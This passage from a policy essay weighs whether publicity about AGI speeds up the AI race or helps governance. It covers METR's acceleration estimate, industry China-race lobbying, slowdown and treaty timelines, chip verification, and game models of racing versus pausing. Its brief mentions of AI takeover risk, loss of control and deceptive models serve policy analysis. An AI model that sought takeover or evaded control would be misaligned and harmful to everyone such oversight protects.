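Sales do not yet cover the investment, though. In a later article, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, about a seventh of what the four big companies planned to spend in the year. The comparison is rough, because those companies also build data centres for other customers and for their own products. But some of the investment must depend on what people expect AI to earn later, and talk of AGI could raise those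 expectations, which would speed up AI even if investors weren't thinking about China.

The companies' own spending forecasts are a rough test of whether alarm quickly brings in money. In January 2026 they expected to spend at least $640 billion that year, and by July they expected to spend $720–745 billion. In late October, after September's warnings, which were the loudest yet, the top of the range was $5 billion lower, and Microsoft had cut its forecast because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. But companies can't change a year's construction plans in a few weeks, so this rules out only an immediate effect. The rise between January and July is harder to interpret because it spans both the Mythos announcement and months of fast-growing revenue, and part of it appears only because Fitzgerald had to estimate Microsoft's January figure.

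AI developers seem to speed up more in response to rivals' products than to warnings. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, OpenAI strengthened its own hacking model, and Jie Tang of Z.ai promised a Chinese equivalent by the end of the year. Both companies wanted to match what Mythos could do, though Anthropic's warning also helped advertise it.

### AI as a cause of faster AI research

By late 2026 AI was also speeding up its own development. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff, who took no payment, spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

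METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

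*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

If both central estimates are right, publicity can have directly contributed only a little to Anthropic's recent speedup. Taking its pace in 2024 and 2025 as 1, the company now works at a pace of 2, and AI's help supplied 0.8 of the increase. That leaves 0.2, a tenth of the current pace, for all other causes together, such as better management, new staff, rivalry and publicity. Publicity could have contributed more indirectly, because AI needs chips to do research, and talk of AGI may have attracted some of the money that paid for them. Critics also think that publicity had already raised the pace of 2024 and 2025, which the estimate uses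 as its starting point.

By contrast, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its own work. AI was automating some parts of the research, but Decrypt reported that about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute. Then, in an interview that appeared on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

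These findings can be reconciled. Anthropic may be further along, and AI can take over a growing share of Google's research without speeding up overall progress if other sources of progress are slowing down. Companies also have reason to downplay rapid acceleration in a safety report, where it could oblige them to take costly precautions, and to emphasize it in an interview about new products. METR had less reason to bias its answer in either direction. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well that evidence supports the estimate.

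According to METR, Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that might help rival developers speed up. Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep them secret, but the risk is real, because the facts that would best help officials judge how fast AI is improving could also help other companies improve theirs. Publishing such details is more directly hazardous than drawing attention to AGI, because it could reveal methods that rivals may not know.

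The headline figure also caused alarm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the assessment had convinced many people that AGI was closer. Here the acceleration clearly caused the publicity, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that publicity causes acceleration whenever the two rise together.

### How technology companies promoted the China race

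Publicity might also have persuaded Washington that it was in a race. In 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Yi-Ling Liu and Coleman Snell studied who did the persuading by tracing how the technology industry had used the idea of a race with China, and which policies it had promoted that way. Liu described the results in Transformer, with examples from newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress and companies' submissions to the government.

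Companies used the argument about a race with China to support very different requests. Defence suppliers wanted a larger military budget for AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a contract worth $249 million. Other companies wanted fewer rules. Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that warned Californians SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI", and Meta funded a group that ran advertisements about the race on Facebook and television.

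Companies even cited the AI race on both sides of the dispute over chip controls. Anthropic used it to argue for tighter controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Since the same argument can support either policy, it cannot explain why each company chose the one it did.

Abiri shows that Anthropic, which did not play down the danger, used race language in its 2025 advice to the White House, just as OpenAI and Google did.

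Some politicians picked up the argument from the industry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development to American values, and that several senators then did the same. Tegmark has credited the pause letter with prompting hearings in the Senate. If he is right about the "Oversight of AI" hearings, the letter also helped give the companies a chance to make their case to senators.

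Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison is reasonable, but the study shows who used the race argument and what they asked for, not what officials would have done otherwise. The Pentagon had its own reasons to worry about China, and a budget that grew after a company's testimony may have been growing anyway. Similarly, a law that followed an open letter may already have been in preparation.

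The study does show that safety advocates did not invent the race. Mark Zuckerberg was already citing Chinese competition in 2018, and Trump's advisers kept talking about a race while dismissing the idea that AGI was near.

People concerned about AI risk may still have contributed to the AI race. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on the 2022 chip controls to a few people, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. Two institutions that appear to have shaped Biden's policy, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. After ChatGPT came out, ideas long familiar in writing about AI risk became popular among officials: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate for good. Biden's officials also worried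 about losing control of AI, but their China policy depended on the belief that whoever built AGI first would dominate.

The industry and the government sometimes reused safety advocates' claims for their own purposes, and some people who warned of the danger argued for the race themselves. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, for example, Dario Amodei described a strategy in which allied democracies would expand AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips.

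Whether the chip controls count as racing is debatable. They were meant to slow China down and did not directly speed up American companies. They add to the race if China responds by building faster, or if the United States uses the lead they protect to go faster instead of testing more carefully.

Transformer also has an interest in this story. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), might prefer an account that blames the industry. But Liu disclosed the connection and named the foundation among those that influenced Biden's policy.

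### How critics and supporters count

Critics of publicity cite effects from long before 2023. Issawiki's *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety* quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who wrote that many of the most talented people he knew working on AGI had become interested partly because of arguments about safety. He thought this had probably sped up progress towards AGI while doing little to make it safe. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy recalled Nielsen's view that one of the largest effects of concern about AI risk was the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger thought people worried about AI had given this possibility too little attention, though he did not say Nielsen was right.

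Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. This may be the critics' most concrete example, since a funder worried about catastrophe was paying a company trying to build AGI. Microsoft later invested more than 400 times as much, although early money can matter more to a young organisation than the amount suggests.

The critics' evidence therefore mostly concerns small circles of scientists and donors before ChatGPT. It is much weaker evidence about publicity in 2026, when any ambitious engineer or investor has already heard of AGI.

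Supporters of publicity point to the laws and institutes now in place, the officials who understand the subject, and the public opposition that companies have to take into account. By mid-2026 about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Supporters also say that governance has advanced slowly because advocacy is underfunded. By one 2025 estimate, American AI governance had more than three researchers for every advocate. According to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, 84 of the 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with industry. Supporters argue that many officials have never had a serious conversation about AGI, and that one meeting seldom changes anyone's mind.

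If advocates were too few to win strong laws, as the underfunding argument holds, they were probably too few to start a race, but they also can't claim much credit for the laws that did pass. The argument also fits the 2026 elections badly, because groups that wanted more regulation outspent the industry's side. Supporters of the argument could answer that the election money went toward reaching voters, while the few hundred officials who would draft a law or negotiate a treaty still heard mostly from companies.

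### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute comes from different baselines. Critics tend to compare what happened with a world in which people talked little about AGI in the 2010s, so the leading laboratories started later or not at all, while supporters compare it with one in which ChatGPT came out on schedule and nobody had prepared any rules. Both could be right, since warnings may have sped up AI when the field was small and helped governance once it was large. Only the supporters' baseline matters to someone deciding whether to run a campaign in 2027, because OpenAI already exists. Barnett's baseline, in which governments regulate AI heavily whatever advocates do, would reduce both the credit and the blame that publicity deserves.

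The question of credit is especially difficult for Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI because they were alarmed by its pace, and the company has supported SB 53 and let METR inspect its research. It has also built some of the most capable models in the world and, by METR's estimate, is now improving them twice as fast as before. We should count all of this if we consider Anthropic part of the safety movement, and none of it if we consider it an ordinary company, even though critics are tempted to count only the models and supporters only the safety work.

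Dates also matter in assigning credit for METR's access to Anthropic. On 12 September, Amodei asked companies to admit outside evaluators, but METR had been at Anthropic since 12 August. The public alarm that followed Coxon's resignation therefore cannot have led Anthropic to admit METR.

The two sides also disagree about how much weak rules count. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Supporters can point out that an outsider publicly disagreed with a company about its own safety policy, while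 critics can point out that the company wrote the threshold, decided when it had been met, and controlled what the outsider could publish.

The value of such rules depends partly on what follows them. Illinois built on SB 53's approach by requiring annual independent audits, which suggests that disclosure can be a first step. Biden's reporting rule, by contrast, was revoked. A revoked rule can do more harm than good if it makes later laws harder to pass, as some advocates think his order may have. They argue that it tied AI safety to one party and turned Republicans, who had been fairly neutral on the subject, against it.

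A future treaty could matter more than everything governments have done so far. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world keeps working about as hard to prevent one as it does today, and about 19% with a strong international agreement and a slowdown. For anyone who accepts numbers like these, a campaign that makes such an agreement slightly more likely is valuable even if it never gets a law passed. Critics can object that people could justify almost any campaign by pointing to a treaty no government has agreed to.

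Counting only what has already happened would exclude both a treaty and the critics' greatest fear, a government crash programme to build AGI. So far, the best evidence that a treaty is possible is a US–China dialogue with an incident channel that neither government has defined. For an American crash programme, it is a commission's advice and a president's repeated comparisons with the Manhattan Project. Anyone who includes one of these futures has to include the other and explain why publicity makes one of them more likely.

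## How timelines and the existing race change the value of publicity

A treaty and a government crash programme are still only possibilities, so anyone weighing a new campaign has to compare guesses. A simple formula helps show which guesses matter, but it is only an illustration because nobody has measured its inputs.

Suppose publicity raises the chance of a binding slowdown by q, and that the slowdown would delay AGI by M months. Suppose publicity also speeds up the race and so brings AGI forward by d months. The expected gain, in months, is

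qM − d

If q is 0.05 and M is 24, the better chance of a slowdown is worth 1.2 months. A critic who thinks publicity brings AGI forward by three months would calculate a net loss of 1.8 months. Someone who thinks companies are already going nearly as fast as they can might put d at 0.5 and calculate a net gain of 0.7 months. These two people could disagree about whether to run a campaign even if they agreed about its political effects. To break even, the campaign would have to raise the chance of a slowdown by 12.5 percentage points on the critic's estimate of d, but by only about 2 on the other person's.

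The formula gives every month equal value, though a month is worth more if researchers use it to learn how to control AI. It leaves out the risk that a crash programme could provoke a war. It also assumes that a slowdown is good, but a bad law might stop companies from releasing models while letting them keep developing them in private.

### How much delay a slowdown would buy

Twenty-four months is far more than current proposals would achieve. In November 2026 Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build later ones. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated that this rule would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Multiplying that delay by a q of 0.05 gives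 five to eight days.

But a modest rule may be easier to pass. Raising the chance of a four-month delay by 30 percentage points is worth as much as raising the chance of a two-year delay by 5 points.

Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks his formula slightly underestimates the effect. But a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. That could matter more than the postponement, and the formula doesn't account for it.

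A pause agreed with China could last longer, but the economist Li Gan argues that it would become harder to maintain every month. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), two countries, one six months behind the other, stop improving their AI but continue safety research and keep adding chips. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret, which gives the other time to notice and restart. After two years of adding chips, it would need less than six months. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond. After 18.9 months, the monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth to at least one country.

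The limit rises to 25.5 months if the countries carry out matching safety research that each can verify, and to 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries cannot sustain any agreement.

A pause also delays AGI by less than the length of the pause. Gan assumes that research capacity doubles every year, even during a pause, so developers restart with more computing power and make up some of the lost time. The table uses his equation for progress to show how much later AI would surpass top experts in every field if a pause began when AI could automate the engineering work in AI research.

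| Length of pause | Delay (M) | Value if q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 18.9 months | 9 months | 0.5 months |
| 25.5 months | 14 months | 0.7 months |
| 31.8 months | 18 months | 0.9 months |
| 39 months | 24 months | 1.2 months |

On these assumptions, a two-year delay requires a pause of more than three years, which is longer than any of the three limits. With the shortest pause, even someone who puts d at 0.5 would only break even. An agreement that limited chips as well as research would lose less of its effect. Gan's figures are illustrative, and some of their assumptions are extreme, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed.

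### "Too successful too soon"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worried in 2023 that outreach about AI risk had been "too successful too soon". He thought AI that could threaten humanity's survival was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30. If so, by 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and some ordinary harms, but nothing close to extinction. The politicians who had spoken up in 2023 would look silly, and they would be harder to win back just as the real danger approached. In the formula, early publicity would then reduce q for every later campaign.

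He did not conclude that the outreach was a mistake, since governments might need that much time to prepare. He wanted advocates to say openly that they did not know when dangerous AI would arrive, and to work with researchers who studied present harms, because those researchers were likely to look right first.

One person replied that AI would still be doing impressive new things in 2033, so few people would think the warnings had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Another expected harmful incidents to keep people worried, and mentioned a chatbot that had apparently contributed to a suicide. A more pessimistic commenter thought people would enjoy the products and blame "doomers" for delaying them. This commenter expected any backlash to be about jobs and misinformation, and thought it might restrict what companies sold without stopping their research.

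The embarrassment has not come so far, mainly because AI improved so quickly. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes September's AP-NORC poll, in which only 8% of Americans thought AI was developing too slowly. But the pessimist was partly right about the laws, since California's companion chatbot law exempts bots used only for internal research.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry applies better to warnings with dates, such as the fear Amodei expressed in September 2026 that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If nothing like that is possible by the end of 2027, opponents of regulation will have a specific claim to quote.

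Publicity may also matter less than either side thinks. *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* argues that most people have never really imagined a machine with its own goals, and that seeing one could change their minds within weeks, as happened with COVID. A campaign before then would add little to q, because people would change their minds mostly in response to events. But the essay accepts that they might do so too late. It also warns that a panic could slow American developers enough to make the race with China a close one, which would tempt both countries to cut corners.

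### Could anyone have used extra time in 2023?

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers could not have done much with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to control stronger AI, he wrote, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He expects an extra year or two to help a lot now because today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

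If he is right, any months lost to publicity before 2023 matter less too. Suppose early warnings brought AGI forward by three months, but researchers had little to study in those months, so each was worth a tenth of a month today. The loss would be 0.3 months in today's terms. If the same publicity made a slowdown in the late 2020s more likely, and that increased chance was worth 1.2 months, the publicity did more good than harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to publicity that speeds up the race now, when by Amodei's account each month is valuable.

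Amodei's argument is much stronger for alignment research than for governance. Officials did not need a deceptive model to design inspections, hire staff or open talks with China. The signatories of the pause letter wanted to use some of the six months to write shared safety rules, which did not require better models either. Amodei runs a company that would have had to stop, so he had reason to dislike the idea, though this does not make him wrong about the research.

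Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time is needed now. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States could not slow down for many years on its own and stay ahead, so Lifland wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Publicity can succeed by changing policy in Washington alone if a year is enough, but it has to help produce a treaty if many years are needed.

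### The years a treaty takes

Arms control agreements usually take years to negotiate. The START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear weapons, was signed in 1991 after nine years of negotiation, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Strategic nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow took 3.4 years on average. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) reports that the Council of Europe's convention on AI took about two years, but the convention does not limit how capable AI can become.

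A researcher who compared such precedents in 2023 estimated that a US–China agreement to regulate the training of dangerous models would take about four years, with a 90% range of two to eight years. That period begins only once officials and the public in both countries are alarmed enough to accept extreme measures. He thought it 90% likely that an agreement would require alarm among officials in at least one of the countries, and 60% likely that it would also require public alarm there. These views gave him more reason than most to favour publicity, but he also worried that it might speed up AI.

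The alarm of September 2026 was probably not enough to lead to an agreement, since Trump called the fears a hoax and Beijing saw Amodei's proposal as an attack on China. Even if it was enough, an agreement that took four years would come in late 2030, with a range from 2028 to 2034.

Negotiators would also need a way to catch cheats. Nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, according to Uppsala University (2026). In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), researchers mostly at RAND describe six ways to check how a country uses large numbers of AI chips:

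- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

The methods that rely on people could start fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. Such a government could probably evade the technical methods until engineers had made substantial progress.

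Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) reach a similar conclusion, but stress that access can often replace technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in. They also think engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Publicity could help with inspections, which mainly require political will. The processors require money and engineers, which governments could pay for without alarming anybody.

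A shock could speed all of this up. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as threats that led rivals to cooperate relatively quickly. But a crisis does not shorten the time needed to build and test a device, so negotiators would have to use whatever devices were ready.

The value of publicity therefore depends on when AGI arrives. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, as Aschenbrenner expects, a treaty prompted by a campaign in 2027 would almost certainly come too late. Publicity could still win a waiting period or an emergency order, which would save weeks or months. If AGI is five to ten years away, a campaign now could lead to a treaty in time, and q and M could both be much larger. If it is 20 years away, advocates could wait for better evidence, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry about looking foolish becomes serious again.

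### Has the ship sailed?

The other uncertain number is d, the time publicity takes away. Tamsin Leake worried that campaigning for a pause would persuade some governments to build AI themselves. A commenter replied that "this ship has long since sailed", because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already had enough money and talent to end the world. The commenter thought the chance that governments would work towards a treaty was worth any risk that they would join the race.

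Leake answered that attention was a matter of degree and that a treaty would probably gain a few years at most, so advocates had to compare amounts. The commenter accepted this and said the priority was to "kick the can down the road" for a few years, then try to do it again. By the end, they were arguing about the sizes of q, M and d.

For companies, d is probably small by now. Customers, rival products and AI's own help with research explain most of the recent acceleration, and shortages of chips and electricity limit how much extra money from excited investors can speed up AGI. Someone who expects AGI within a year has even less reason to worry about new investment, since a data centre ordered today might not be ready in time.

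Publicity could still draw in governments, because neither the US nor China has started a crash programme to build AGI. Either could move chips, power and researchers from other uses to a single project. If publicity raised the chance of such a programme by 5 percentage points, and the programme would bring AGI forward by a year, that would add 0.6 months to d. At 10 points it would add 1.2 months, which would cancel the gain from a 5-point higher chance of a two-year delay. A low d therefore depends on governments not starting such a programme, whatever the companies are doing.

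Saturation reduces q as well. If everyone who matters has already heard about AGI, another campaign will do little to speed up or slow the race. Advocates can do more to slow it only by telling people something new, such as how AGI's builders could lose control of it.

### When a state would choose to stop

The model that Roussel and colleagues built can also show how much a state's best choice depends on what its rival does. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause, and the game ends when one of them builds superintelligence. W is again the winner's advantage, and C is the harm from losing control:

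| Outcome | Value to a state |
|---|---|
| It wins and keeps control of the AI | 1 |
| Its rival wins and keeps control | 1 − W |
| The winner loses control | −C |

A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that pauses and wins has none. But pausing slows a state down. When the paper's measure of technological uncertainty is 0.1, a state that is level with its rival has a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause, but only 18% if it pauses and the rival races.

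Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1), and losing control would be twice as bad as winning safely would be good (C = 2). The model then gives a state these average results:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| **It races** | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Each state does best by copying the other. Both would be better off if both paused, but a state loses more by pausing alone than it gains by joining a pause. It should therefore pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too. If C rises to 5, being 20% sure is enough. Fear of losing control can thus make up for a lack of trust. This is the best theoretical argument for publicizing the danger.

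When two states are evenly matched, the result depends on C. If C is below about 1.6, both race, even though each might prefer that neither did. If C is above about 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. Between those values, both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes. Gan also finds that mutual racing remains stable even when an agreement is possible, so a campaign that convinced both governments of the danger could still fail if neither expected the other to stop.

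An unequal race is harder to end. If one state has an 80% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will join a mutual pause if C is above 0.04. The state that is behind will join only if C is above 3.1, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. If the United States is ahead, China needs more persuading than the United States does, yet most of the publicity has targeted Americans.

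The model favours a pause in some ways, because it assumes that pausing removes all the danger and that leaders care about their country's interests rather than the next election. It also leaves out the difficulty of detecting cheating. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real states make many decisions over time and that the loser may keep building after the race ends. They base the 15% on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes this bad, but leaders may not believe the researchers.

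### Fear of AI and desire for it

What leaders believe changes how large C has to be before they will stop. The table shows the lowest value at which evenly matched states would keep to a mutual pause:

| Believed chance that a winner that raced loses control | W = 0.7 | W = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 15% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Leaders need less reason to stop if they see evidence that AI is hard to control (a move down the table), and more if they hear talk of military dominance (a move to the right).

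A single warning can raise both C and W. Suppose a president thinks a race carries a 15% risk, puts W at 0.7, and thinks losing control would be about as bad as winning would be good, so C is 1. The president would join a pause, because at that W, C needs to be only 0.8. An adviser then explains that superintelligence could kill millions of people and would let its owner disarm every rival. The president now puts C at 1.5 and W at 1. At the higher W, C would have to reach 1.6 for the president to join a pause, so the president decides to race despite being more frightened of AI than before.
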